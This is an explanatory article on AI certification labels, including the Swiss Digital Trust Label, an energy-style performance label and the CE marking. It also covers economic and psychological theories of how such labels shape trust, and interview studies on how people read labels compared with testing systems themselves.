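# Certification labels and trust in AI systems: what a label changes and when people rely on their own tests

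## What an AI label says, and the two kinds of trust it involves

An AI label is a mark on a product, web page or app that gives people information about an artificial intelligence (AI) system they cannot inspect for themselves. These labels are modelled on older ones, such as the organic seal on food and the coloured energy scale on refrigerators. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) point out that laypeople usually lack the knowledge to judge whether an AI system is robust, is fair or handles their data carefully. A label is meant to save them from having to make that judgement. Researchers study whether labels change what people believe about a system and what they do with it, and how labels compare with trying the system out.

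A label involves two kinds of trust, trust in the AI system and trust in the label itself. Trusting the label means believing that somebody awarded it honestly and competently and that what it states is true. A person can have either kind of trust without the other, and a data scientist interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) called them "two different things".

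A traveller with a nut allergy points her phone at a menu in a language she cannot read, and an app translates it. In the app store, the app carries a seal for trustworthy AI. She may trust both the seal and the app, and order. She may trust the seal but still ask the waiter, because it certifies how the app handles her photographs, not whether it translates the local word for cashew correctly. She may think any company can buy such a seal but order anyway, because the app has worked well in languages she can read. Or she may think the seal is just advertising and machine translation is unreliable, and eat somewhere else.

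A survey showing that people believe a label therefore doesn't show that they would depend on the labelled system. High trust in the system doesn't show that people believe the label either, because some may trust the system but not the label.

### Basic terms

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system without being able to check or control everything it does. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the system that would justify that trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. A translation app that translates every allergen correctly is trustworthy in that respect even if no traveller trusts it.

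Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as ordering the dish that the app describes as free of nuts. It differs from declared trust, which is what people say about their trust. Scenario experiments can measure declared trust but not reliance, because participants rate a system from a description without using it, so they have no output to follow or reject.

Trust in an AI system can be too high as well as too low. It is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard because it applies to each case. The person must follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose an app is right about eight dishes out of ten, and a user accepts eight of its ten answers. Her overall trust matches the app's record. But if the two answers she rejects are correct, she has accepted both wrong ones, so she has relied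 on the app inappropriately in four cases out of ten.

Stated accuracy is the accuracy a user is told the system has, such as 95 per cent in the app's description. Observed accuracy is the accuracy the user sees while using or testing it. If a user tries the app on twenty dishes whose names she already knows and finds seventeen translations correct, she has observed an accuracy of 85 per cent. This is an example of own testing, in which users try a system on tasks they choose, before or during use. If the system does worse or better than she was led to expect, the gap she feels is an expectation violation.

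### From criteria to reader

A certification label is the result of several steps. Somebody writes criteria, for example that a service must encrypt data in transit. An auditor checks the service against the criteria and writes a report, which the issuer uses to decide whether to award the label. The provider then displays the label, and readers draw conclusions from it. Information is lost at every step. Readers rarely see the auditor's report and may never look up the criteria, and the label looks the same even if someone made a mistake earlier.

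It also matters who does the audit. Scharowski and colleagues distinguish audits by the company itself, by its contractors, and by independent third parties. Outside auditors may not get access to processes that the company guards as trade secrets. Companies typically do not publish what their internal auditors find, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone acted on the findings. Researchers also disagree about how much any audit can show about an AI system.

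Labels also differ in form. A certification label shows that a system passed an audit against set criteria. It is either present or absent, so a service that barely passed carries the same mark as one that passed easily. A graded label shows how well a system did on a scale with several levels, like the Nutri-Score on food packaging. A performance label describes how well a model works, such as its accuracy, robustness or energy use. These types can overlap, since a performance label may use a graded scale.

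Technical documentation is separate from a label, but often covers the same ground in more depth. A model card describes a model's purpose, design, assumptions and performance. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, the reasons for collecting it, the collection method and the recommended uses. Scharowski and colleagues note that both suit practitioners and regulators better than members of the public, who often lack both access to the documents and the training to use them. An auditor can use a model card as evidence, and a label can then present the auditor's verdict in a form that takes a few seconds to read.

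### The Digital Trust Label

The Digital Trust Label is a Swiss certification label for digital services, including those that use AI. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation in Geneva, began work on it in 2020 and launched it in January 2022. Early adopters included the reinsurer Swiss Re, the telecommunications company Swisscom and Swiss Post. The foundation's *Digital Trust Label* compares the label to a cross between an organic label and a nutrition table. The mark shows that a service meets the mandatory criteria, and users can also find information on four aspects of the service.

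The original 35 criteria fall under those four aspects. Twelve concern security, such as data encryption. Eight concern data protection, nine concern the reliability of the service, and six concern fair user interaction, which includes equal treatment of users and openness about automated decisions.

A company applies voluntarily and chooses which service to have certified, such as a chatbot. According to Scharowski and colleagues, third-party auditors hold a scoping call with the company, audit the service against the catalogue and report the result for each criterion. A separate committee of auditing experts checks the report, and the company must fix any shortcomings before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, and auditors audit the service twice in that time. Some applicants have failed, according to ThePrint, an Indian news outlet. This counts in the label's favour, because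 a label that every applicant received would not help anyone choose between services.

In January 2025 the foundation handed the scheme to SGS, a large testing and certification company that had long been its auditing partner (SGS, *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label*, 2025). The company that audits the services now also runs the label. SGS offers applicants a fixed-price audit, a review of the findings by a panel of experts, and a label valid for three years (SGS, *Digital Trust Label Certification*).

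It also gives the number of criteria as 35, but the foundation's latest catalogue contains 43. *Digital Trust Criteria* (Swiss Digital Initiative, 2024), which took effect in June 2024, has fourteen criteria on security, nine on data protection, thirteen on reliability and seven on fair user interaction. The foundation added several of them with generative AI in mind. For instance, providers must explain when the AI might be unreliable and make their best efforts to keep a trained system from leaking personal data. A customer who reads both documents cannot tell which version of the criteria a newly awarded label is based on.

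For someone deciding whether to follow a system's advice, the most important fact about the catalogue is that none of its 43 criteria sets a minimum accuracy. One requires the provider to have ways to assess the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms, and to let users ask for a human review of an output. Another calls for a policy of reviewing and improving accuracy. A provider could satisfy both with a system that is often wrong, as long as it measures the errors, works to reduce them and discloses the system's limits. For the traveller, such a label would be a reason to let the app process her photographs, but only a weak reason to eat the dish.

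### An energy-style label for AI models

Fischer and colleagues, most of them at TU Dortmund University in Germany, studied a performance label that imitates the EU energy label for household appliances. The label is meant to show people without training in machine learning the trade-off between how well a model predicts and the resources needed to run it. A program called STREP generates the labels from test results. The researchers used two prototype labels, one for MobileNetV3Small and one for an EfficientNet model. Both models sort photographs into categories, and the test data came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers commonly use to compare such models.

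The label covers four properties. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Robustness here means how well the model handles pictures altered to mislead it. Running time and power draw show how fast the model runs and how much electricity it uses. Each property has an icon coloured on a traffic-light scale, and a compound score combines the four into one grade.

Both the colours and the compound score need careful reading. The colours rate a model against other models rather than against a fixed requirement. A green icon for accuracy therefore means that the model is accurate for its kind. It may still be wrong too often for the buyer's purpose, since sorting X-rays requires more accuracy than sorting holiday pictures.

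The compound score depends on how much weight each property gets, and users of the software can change the weights. In a simplified example with invented numbers and only two properties, model A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for power draw, while model B scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, at 0.75 to A's 0.65. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent, A scores higher, at 0.80 to B's 0.72. It is useful for a company to be able to set the weights to fit its own priorities, but a reader who sees only the final grade needs to know whose priorities the weights reflect.

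The Dortmund label and the Swiss Digital Trust Label cover almost none of the same things. The Dortmund label has no entry for privacy, fair treatment or customer complaints, and the Digital Trust Label gives no figure for accuracy or electricity. The Dortmund label was also a prototype without an established issuer, and the researchers asked their interviewees who should issue it. Findings about how people respond to one label may therefore not apply to the other.

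### The CE marking and ISO/IEC 42001

People can easily mistake two official-looking marks for consumer ratings of AI. The first is the CE marking, the letters familiar from toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, extends it to "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for hiring, education and access to essential services. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines the marking as the provider's own indication that its system conforms to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and to any other EU law that prescribes the mark.

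Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in its wording before the 2026 amendments, providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. They do this without a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Biometric systems can require a notified body, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law follows the procedures of that law. Where a notified body has taken part, its identification number follows the letters CE, according to the European Commission's *Article 48*. The number distinguishes an outside assessment from a self-assessment, though few shoppers are likely to know this. For a system used online, the provider must supply a digital marking that users can easily reach, for example through the system's interface.

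The marking has no grades and no accuracy figure. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, which a job applicant screened by an AI system would normally have no reason to see.

These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. Until then, a CE marking on a product that contains AI will generally relate to other EU laws, such as those on product safety.

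The second mark is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its work with AI. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* lists governance, risk management and continual improvement among the standard's subjects. Unlike most CE markings under Annex III, the certificate involves an outside assessor. ISO (2025) classes certification as a third-party activity and sets requirements for the bodies that carry it out. These bodies certify the organisation's management system rather than its individual products, so a company may sell both an excellent translation app and a poor one under the same certificate.

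## Theories of how a label could create trust

A certificate given to both an excellent translation app and a poor one cannot help a traveller choose between them. Theories of labelling disagree about what would help her. It may depend on how hard the label is to get, who issues it, how carefully she reads it or what she already thinks of the app. Researchers took most of these theories from economics and psychology and applied them to seals on online shops long before anyone labelled AI. *Toward a Unified View of IS Certification* (Löbbers and Siegfried, 2018) reviewed 53 studies of these seals and found that some seals raised trust or willingness to buy and others did not. It classed sixteen of the studies as having no explicit theory. Without a theory, it is hard to interpret a seal's failure to raise trust, because the cause could be a lax audit, an unknown issuer or a shopper who never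 looked at the seal.

### Signalling theory

Signalling theory deals with exchanges in which one side knows more about quality than the other. A provider can find out how often its AI system fails, while a customer usually cannot. The customer therefore looks for a signal, which is something visible that the provider can choose to acquire. A signal is informative only if providers of bad systems find it harder to obtain than providers of good ones.

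*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) derived this condition for education. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is below 1 unit, both groups meet it and the employer still cannot tell them apart. If it is above 2, nobody studies. If it is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants find it worthwhile to meet it, so a diploma identifies them even if their education taught them nothing useful.

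For an AI label, the work a provider must do to pass the audit plays the role of education. A company with sound security has already done most of that work, while a careless one would have to rebuild its systems. A flat fee does not distinguish the two, because both pay the same. Lins, Becker and colleagues, in *A Design Theory for Certification Presentations*, put the usual cost of a certification at $2,500 to $75,000 a year, which a bad provider with many customers could easily afford. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that advertise their own abilities. Their claims distinguish reliable agents from unreliable ones only if keeping up a false claim costs more than it earns.

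### Trust in the label as a belief about award rates

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the amount by which a label should change a reader's mind:

P(good | label) = P(label | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(label | good) × P(good) + P(label | bad) × P(bad)]

Suppose there are 200 systems, half of them good, and 90 of the 100 good ones get the label. If 30 of the 100 bad ones also get it, 90 of the 120 labelled systems are good, so a labelled system has a 75 per cent chance of being good. If 80 bad ones get it instead, only 90 of the 170 labelled systems are good, or 53 per cent, which is barely higher than the 50 per cent a reader would have assumed without the label.

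For a given mix of good and bad systems, the probability that a labelled system is good depends on the ratio between the rates at which good and bad systems get the label. Suppose there are 100 of each, and 90 good and 30 bad systems get the label. A labelled system is then good with a probability of 75 per cent, and an unlabelled one with a probability of 12.5 per cent. In a voluntary scheme that few providers join, perhaps only 9 good and 3 bad systems get the label. The ratio is still three to one, so the probability for a labelled system is still 75 per cent. But the probability for an unlabelled system rises to 48 per cent, so a missing label is now very weak evidence that a system is bad.

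Readers do not know the true award rates, so their trust in the label is their belief about those rates. Given the same label, a reader who thinks the auditors turn away most bad systems will put the chance that the system is good at 75 per cent, while one who thinks they let nearly everything through will put it at 53 per cent. A reader who finds the two possibilities equally likely should settle on 62 per cent.

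The belief also depends on what the reader means by "good". The Swiss Digital Trust Label sets no minimum accuracy, so a traveller who is sure that its auditors are honest may still expect accurate and inaccurate translation apps to earn it about equally often. In that case, the label doesn't help her judge whether an app is accurate.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared how often trustworthy and untrustworthy websites held real seals. He used automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat, to look for problems such as junk mail and unwanted software on about half a million popular sites. By this measure, 94.6 per cent of sites with a privacy seal from the issuer TRUSTe were trustworthy, against 97.5 per cent of sites without one. His counts imply that about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with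 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a reader who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal. BBBOnLine, a rival issuer, examined applicants in more detail, and 284 of the 287 sites with its seal were trustworthy. This was a better result, but with so few failures the difference could be chance.

TRUSTe (2006) had rejected this conclusion when the study first circulated, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. But the failure rate does not show whether bad applicants failed more often than good ones, or whether bad sites were more likely to apply. A stronger defence is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor measured different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could earn the privacy seal honestly and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman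 answers that users take such seals as a general sign of good conduct.

A label should disappear once people realise it is uninformative. Edelman suggests that it can persist when people learn slowly, because later members profit from the reputation that earlier, better members built. The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how the earlier members behaved at the time, so he judged them by their later conduct.

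Signalling theory also predicts when an outside label is worth most. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) analysed 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards. Sellers could pay an outside company to grade a card, describe its condition themselves for free, or make no claim. They paid for grading more often when a card was valuable and when their reputation was weak. A good reputation raised the price of cards that sellers had described themselves, but not of cards graded by an outside company.

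Kido and Ohtsubo treat reputation as collateral, since a respected seller has more to lose from a false claim. With the baseline values of their model, buyers can fully believe the most reputable seller's description of any card worth up to about 0.71 units, and outside grading becomes the better choice above 1.00. For a seller with a fifth of that reputation, the limits are 0.14 and 0.43. By analogy, a famous company could vouch for its own photo app, while an unknown start-up with a diagnostic system would need an outside audit. The model assumes that bad cards never pass grading, but buyers of AI cannot assume that bad systems never pass an audit.

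Signalling theory would fail as an account of how people behave if they gave a label that anyone can buy as much weight as one that requires a strict audit, even when they knew the difference. A test would therefore have to check what people know about the labels, but Löbbers and Siegfried found no older signalling study that considered whether shoppers recognised or understood the seal.

### Trust transfer

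People may respond to a label because they trust the organisation behind it, even if they have no view about award rates. Lins and colleagues call this trust transference, in which users who find a certifying authority credible extend their trust to the system's owner. Users who cannot judge the system rely on the issuer instead, so the label can work only as well as they trust the issuer. A seal from an unknown body should have no effect, and one from a distrusted body could reduce trust.

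Trust-transfer and signalling theory differ on what happens when an issuer is famous but lax. Under trust transfer, its label still raises trust, but under signalling theory, a reader who judges labels by their award rates and knows the audits are lax would ignore it. A label from an obscure issuer with strict audits should do little under trust transfer but raise trust under signalling theory, provided the reader knows the audits are strict.

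Tests on online shops have had mixed results. In the master's thesis *Third-Party Certification as an Online Point-of-Purchase Strategy*, an experiment with 209 students found that a well-known seal raised trust in an unfamiliar shop. The seal worked by making the students feel more in control of their privacy, so they may have responded to what it promised as well as to who issued it. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (McKnight and colleagues, 2004) tested a privacy seal and the icon of an industry association. According to Löbbers and Siegfried, both slightly lowered trust. This counts against the theory unless the participants did not already know or trust the issuers.

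Transferred trust may also be limited to the company. Lins and colleagues define it as a belief in the system owner's competence, goodwill and honesty. A user can hold that belief about a translation company and still doubt that its app gives the correct local word for cashew. Trust can also transfer from certified companies to the label. Edelman notes that TRUSTe's name gained value from appearing on sites such as Microsoft's and eBay's, and that less trustworthy members later reduced that value.

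### The elaboration likelihood model

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. "Elaboration" means the mental effort people put into a message. People who are willing and able to think a message through take the central route and weigh its arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on a quick cue, such as a logo. Fischer and colleagues suggest that an AI label could work through either route, by giving people a fast impression of a model or by prompting them to think harder about a trade-off such as accuracy against electricity use.

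A tourist without allergies may see the seal, feel reassured and order. The traveller with a nut allergy has a reason to open the audit summary and look for the app's error rate. If she finds only criteria on encryption and complaints, she may trust the translation less than if she had just glanced at the seal. So the presence of the mark should matter more than its criteria for hurried readers, and less than its criteria for careful ones.

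Lins and colleagues used the model to explain why seals shown without explanation often fail to increase trust. Many users do not know what a seal means, and the image alone gives them nothing to think about. The researchers designed presentations that explained more fully what the certification covered. These increased users' trust when they were easy to understand and well argued, though extra length alone would not necessarily have done so.

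The evidence on privacy seals is harder to reconcile. Löbbers and Siegfried cite Lowry and colleagues' finding that these seals influenced people only if they understood them, which suggests the central route. They also cite the same researchers' conclusion that seals help most as quick cues alongside a well-designed site and a good brand. Both can be true if people who have learned what a seal means can later use it as a quick cue.

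Because a label can work through either route, the model can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. To test it fairly, researchers have to decide in advance which readers have a reason to think carefully, and then show those readers either strong or weak assurances. If careful readers responded equally to both, the model would be wrong about labels.

### The tipping-point account

A label's effect may depend on how much people already trust the system. In *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) found in a randomised online experiment with 240 participants that seals made a website seem more trustworthy only if its trustworthiness without them was below a certain threshold. Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, found such a threshold again in an online experiment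 with 191 participants and a field experiment with a sample of 306. Above the threshold, certifications also did not make visitors more likely to register. The proposed reason is that people limit their mental effort and have little use for more reassurance once a site seems good enough.

In Fischer and colleagues' version of the account, labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. Adam and colleagues report only the upper limit. A lower limit is plausible, since a seal on a site that looks like a scam may itself look forged, but it needs its own evidence.

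Bayes' rule alone predicts that a label will have little effect on readers who are already nearly sure that a system is good or bad. If 90 per cent of good systems and 30 per cent of bad ones receive a label, it raises a reader's confidence that a system is good from 50 to 75 per cent, but only from 5 to 14 per cent or from 95 to 98 per cent. Small effects at the extremes therefore don't prove that there is a tipping point. The tipping-point account predicts that the effect stops suddenly, with a clear effect just below the threshold and none just above it, whereas Bayes' rule predicts a gradual decline.

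Wischnewski and colleagues used the tipping point to explain why labels did not raise trust in their scenario experiment on AI. They proposed this explanation after the null result, so it still needs a separate test in which researchers measure trust before showing the label. The explanation would be wrong if the label raised trust just as much in systems that people already trusted highly.

### The trustworthiness assessment model

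People usually see a label alongside other cues, such as the company's logo, the interface, some of the system's answers and perhaps a colleague's praise. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents a trustworthiness assessment model in which users infer a system's trustworthiness from such cues because they cannot observe it directly. The inference is accurate if relevant cues are available and users notice them and interpret them correctly. A label can therefore fail if it certifies something irrelevant to the task, appears on a page that nobody opens, goes unnoticed or misleads users about what it covers.

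Schlicker and colleagues distinguish primary cues, which come from the system itself, from secondary cues, which come from somebody else's assessment of it. An answer the user can check is a primary cue, and a label is a secondary one. A label saves the user time, but it reflects the issuer's standards, which may differ from the user's. Even when two people share a standard, a system may meet it for only one of them. Suppose a user with light skin and a user with dark skin both want an app that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90 per cent accuracy. An app that achieves 95 per cent on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin is good enough only for the first user. Schlicker and colleagues warn that a "trustworthy AI" label may lead people to assume that a system meets their own standards and to skip a closer look. They recommend that such a label come with a summary of the issuer's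 standards.

The model implies that a label should lose influence as people gain other relevant evidence, especially evidence they gather themselves. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences with a system affected laypeople more than information from large-scale testing. They add that reliance also depends on the stakes, so a label could improve people's opinion of a system without changing how they use its output.

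Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input. A system without the property cannot have a valid proof, so under signalling theory this is an ideal label. But most users cannot follow the proof, and a cue they cannot interpret may not affect their trust. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) expected verification to raise trust more than an ordinary certificate, but found that neither made much difference.

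Schlicker and colleagues present no data of their own and acknowledge that their concepts are hard to measure. Their model allows for so many cues that it is compatible with many results. It would still be hard to defend if a label influenced people equally whether or not they had seen a system's answers, or if disclosing the issuer's standards never changed what readers concluded.

### Expectation-violation theory

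Expectation-violation theory predicts that a label raises trust at first but deepens disappointment when people use the system and see it make errors. An app that correctly translates eight out of ten dish names will please a user who expected seven but disappoint a user who expected ten because of its label.

Schlicker and colleagues cite research showing that some people expect automated systems to be nearly perfect, that people underrate a system after seeing it fail, and that early errors affect their judgment more than later ones. Because a label has most of its effect before first use, it may raise expectations just when an error would reduce trust the most.

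A steeper fall in trust among users who rely on a label is not enough to confirm expectation-violation theory, because ordinary learning also produces one. Suppose a good system errs in 5 per cent of cases and a bad one in 30 per cent. A user who relies on the label starts out 75 per cent confident that the system is good, and a user who has seen no label starts at 50 per cent. After a single error, Bayes' rule lowers the first user's confidence to 33 per cent and the second's to 14 per cent. The first user's confidence has fallen further, by 42 points against 36, but remains higher. Expectation-violation theory makes the stronger prediction that disappointment will push the first user's confidence below the second's. Experiments that track users' trust as a system makes errors can distinguish the two explanations.

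A disappointed user must also decide what to blame. If she blames the app, she may switch to another one with the same label. If she concludes that the issuer will certify anything, she loses trust in the label and finds every other system that carries it less convincing.

### Rival predictions

| Theory | When a label should raise trust most | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling theory | Bad systems rarely get the label, and readers know this | Readers trust a lax label as much as a strict one, knowing the difference |
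| Trust transfer | Readers already trust the issuer | Labels from unknown or distrusted issuers work equally well |
| Elaboration likelihood model | Hurried readers see a familiar mark, or careful readers find strong assurances | Careful readers respond equally to strong and weak assurances |
| Tipping-point account | The system seems doubtful without the label (in Fischer and colleagues' version, moderately trustworthy) | The label works just as well on systems that people already trust highly |
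| Trustworthiness assessment model | Readers have little other relevant evidence | The label's influence stays the same whatever else people know |
| Expectation-violation theory | Before use, with a drop below the unlabelled system after errors | After the same errors, people still trust the labelled system at least as much |

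## Interviews: what practitioners and lay people say about labels and testing

Theories of labelling predict how a label changes trust, but they don't cover what people want to learn from a label, whether they read it correctly or when they would rather try the system themselves. Four research teams have interviewed a total of 90 people about these or closely related questions.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, most of whom used or developed AI at work. They recruited through mailing lists and social media, using a call that included a sample label, and interviewed everyone who applied. All applicants had some understanding of AI. One rated themselves a beginner, four as users of ready-made AI services, eight as engineers who had trained basic models and three as experts. Fourteen were men, and five had previously worked with at least one of the researchers.

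The researchers concede that their call for participants probably attracted people who already liked the idea of AI labels rather than sceptics. Interviewees may also have been polite because they were talking to the team that had made the labels. Two members of that team had developed the software behind the labels.

Each interview began with questions about the participant's daily work. The interviewers then showed the labels for MobileNetV3Small and an EfficientNet model, one after the other, and asked what was helpful or confusing. They next showed other sources on MobileNetV3, such as the research paper, a model card and a blog article. Finally, they asked about trust and who should issue labels.

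The team tagged 1,130 passages in the transcripts by theme, using 136 codes. When all the authors re-coded two of the interviews, they agreed about 90 per cent of the time. They filed 205 passages under the limitations of labels and 140 under the benefits. One critic can account for many passages, so the higher count for limitations does not mean that most interviewees opposed labels. Fischer and colleagues found no strong opposition.

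Scharowski and colleagues interviewed twelve lay people for 60 to 90 minutes each, partly to prepare a larger survey. They chose people who had heard of AI and could roughly say what it was, but did not work with it. Ten were women. Five were students, and the others included a bike messenger, a waitress and a retired teacher. The participants discussed uses of AI ranging from music recommendations to medical diagnosis, and then looked at the Swiss Digital Trust Label.

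Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 lay people in the Vancouver area for *EUCA*. They recruited participants in 2019 through online boards and posters in libraries and community centres. The interviews were about how AI systems should explain their decisions, but the researchers also asked what would lead people to trust a system. Participants imagined deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, or using AI to price a house, estimate their risk of diabetes or study birds for an exam.

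Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about certification. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarises their findings. This summary is weaker evidence than the other three teams' own reports because OwnYourAI sells help with certification and the summary gives only the direction of most findings, not the number of people behind them.

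### How people read the labels

A young software developer told Fischer and colleagues that the first label made him feel as if he were shopping for a washing machine. He understood the format at once and found the label very consumer-friendly, but only "if what it says is true".

Interviewees who recognised the label's format did not always understand its contents. In the study's preprint, the researchers counted the passages in which interviewees were confused.

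| Item on the label | What went wrong | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Compound score | Readers could not tell how much each property counted | 20 |
| Robustness | One reader took it to mean few hallucinations, not resistance to altered pictures | 18 |
| Accuracy | Some readers were unsure what the figure meant | 15 |
| Colours | One reader asked what green meant for him | 14 |
| Names of the model and dataset | People outside computer vision did not know the names | 12 |

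The reader who misunderstood robustness, a solution engineer at an IT company, thought it showed that the model "hallucinates very little". Hallucinations are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. The labelled models only sort photographs into categories, so they cannot hallucinate in this sense, and the label did not cover hallucination. Another interviewee said that when people talk about AI today, they mean only large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Someone who thinks of AI this way may read every label as a label for a chatbot, which could explain the engineer's mistake.

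Misreading the compound score could do more harm. MobileNetV3Small received an A although it classified only 63 per cent of the test pictures correctly. EfficientNetB4 received a C but classified 81 per cent correctly. MobileNetV3Small was also less robust, but it used little more than a third of the electricity and just over half the time. A buyer who takes an A to mean the highest accuracy would choose the model that makes about twice as many errors.

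People with AI experience also had this confusion. One of the three self-rated experts asked what weights lay behind the grade, and a software architect could not see how a single value entered the score. Their questions were reasonable, since nobody can work out the weights from the grade alone. Several interviewees noticed the colours of the icons only when they could compare the first label with the second. One suggested adding a second page to explain the measurements. This would help, but it would make the label somewhat slower to use, and interviewees liked its speed.

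The Digital Trust Label avoids technical measurements, but people can still misunderstand its plain wording. Scharowski and colleagues asked 12 participants whether each group of criteria was defined as they had expected from its name. Eleven said yes for security, nine for data protection and eight for reliability, but only two for "fair user interaction". The other ten could therefore have misunderstood what the label promised even if they trusted its issuer. The retired teacher objected that "fair" was subjective and could not be measured as things are in the natural sciences.

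Accuracy figures are easier to understand for some tasks than for others. Almost all the lay people whom Jin and colleagues interviewed understood an error rate when the system chose between categories, such as species of bird. Many struggled with the margin of error given when the system estimated a number, such as the price of a house. A label may therefore need different wording on a property valuation tool than on a bird-recognition app.

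### What people want to know

The lay people in Scharowski and colleagues' interviews worried mostly about how companies stored their data, whether attackers could get at it and who else received it. They thought the label addressed these worries well because it spared them from checking for themselves. Several treated security and data protection as minimum conditions for using AI.

But they wanted figures on how well the AI worked, which were missing. One student proposed requiring that an AI system have been used often enough and been right 99 per cent of the time, rather than 80. The same student valued the label as proof that experts had tested the system, and wanted those experts to test for accuracy as well.

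Some participants feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust", in which people rely on a system without knowing when to question it. The catalogue gives some basis for this fear because it sets no minimum accuracy. But the participants were predicting how people would behave, and the interviews contain no case of anyone following bad advice because of a label.

The Dortmund label gives the accuracy figure that these lay people wanted, but some practitioners who saw it were unconvinced. The data scientist who separated trust in AI from trust in a label about a model's performance doubted that performance figures would help much with trust, and expected that some complex features of a model would never fit on a label. Two others, the head of an AI start-up and a telecommunications researcher, questioned whether the measurements captured what it is like to use a model.

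The lay people and the practitioners can both be right. A buyer has no idea how often a system fails without an accuracy figure, but the figure only measures failures on the test pictures, which may be quite unlike her own. For example, a company that wants to sort photographs of damaged machine parts learns little from a model's score on ImageNet's pictures of everyday objects.

Fischer and colleagues also concluded that a label can direct attention to whatever it displays. When interviewees first described what they needed from AI, they hardly mentioned its use of resources. After they saw the labels, they mentioned energy and predictive quality 20 times each, according to the preprint. The researchers interpreted this as a nudge towards more sustainable choices.

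A simpler possible explanation is that the interviewers prompted the remarks just by asking participants to rate the importance of each property on the label, including energy. Participants also did not have to choose a model, so the interviews cannot show whether their new interest in energy would last if they had to choose between an efficient model and a more accurate one.

### Whose approval would count

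A development engineer at a manufacturing company thought that a label would make AI more trustworthy because professionals had approved it, which is an example of trust transfer. Many of the 16 practitioners liked the idea of a central, official or independent issuer but struggled to name one. The data scientist said that a university's stamp would make a label seem more trustworthy.

Nearly half of the practitioners worried an issuer might be biased. A student thought an issuer could take bribes, and a manager of an analytics platform recalled that producers had tricked the organic-label system. An issuer's good reputation would not reassure these people unless they also had reason to think it would refuse bad applicants.

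Others wanted to do without an authority. One developer said that users themselves should certify AI. Another, who was self-employed, preferred open labelling software because people could then check whether it worked as they imagined. His proposal combines a label with users' own testing, since a sceptical reader could rerun the measurements instead of trusting whoever published them. It would only reassure people who can rerun them or who trust somebody else to.

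The development engineer liked being able to change the weights, and said that if he knew what his boss wanted, he could enter the right weighting and print the label. The professionals' approval would then cover the label's measurements but not its grade.

In Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues' interviews for OwnYourAI, lay users saw certification as a clear sign that they could trust a system. Experts were more sceptical, and their trust depended on how rigorous the certification process was. Signalling theory supports the experts' approach. Both groups preferred independent certifiers, and only one lay user supported private companies in this role.

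They also disagreed about when a certified system should be checked again. Lay users favoured a check every year, while experts wanted one whenever the provider updated the system. The experts have a good argument, since a provider could pass the annual check in January and replace the model in February, and customers would then have a certificate for a system they no longer use. But an annual check is easier to explain, and a provider that updates its model every few weeks might not be able to afford a full audit each time.

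Experts proposed technical safeguards against fraud, such as cryptographic labels, which are hard to forge. Lay users put more emphasis on strict laws and penalties. Both groups wanted compulsory certification for high-risk systems that included tests under real conditions. Neither the Digital Trust Label nor the Dortmund prototype provides this.

### Who would rather test

The head of the AI start-up told Fischer and colleagues that he doubted he could rely on a label and would rather test models himself. He rated himself an expert and developed AI for a living, so he had the skill and access to run tests. He still wanted labels for people who could not run their own tests, and he thought they would be most valuable in presentations to customers. He also liked that a reader who knew the format could skip the longer sources.

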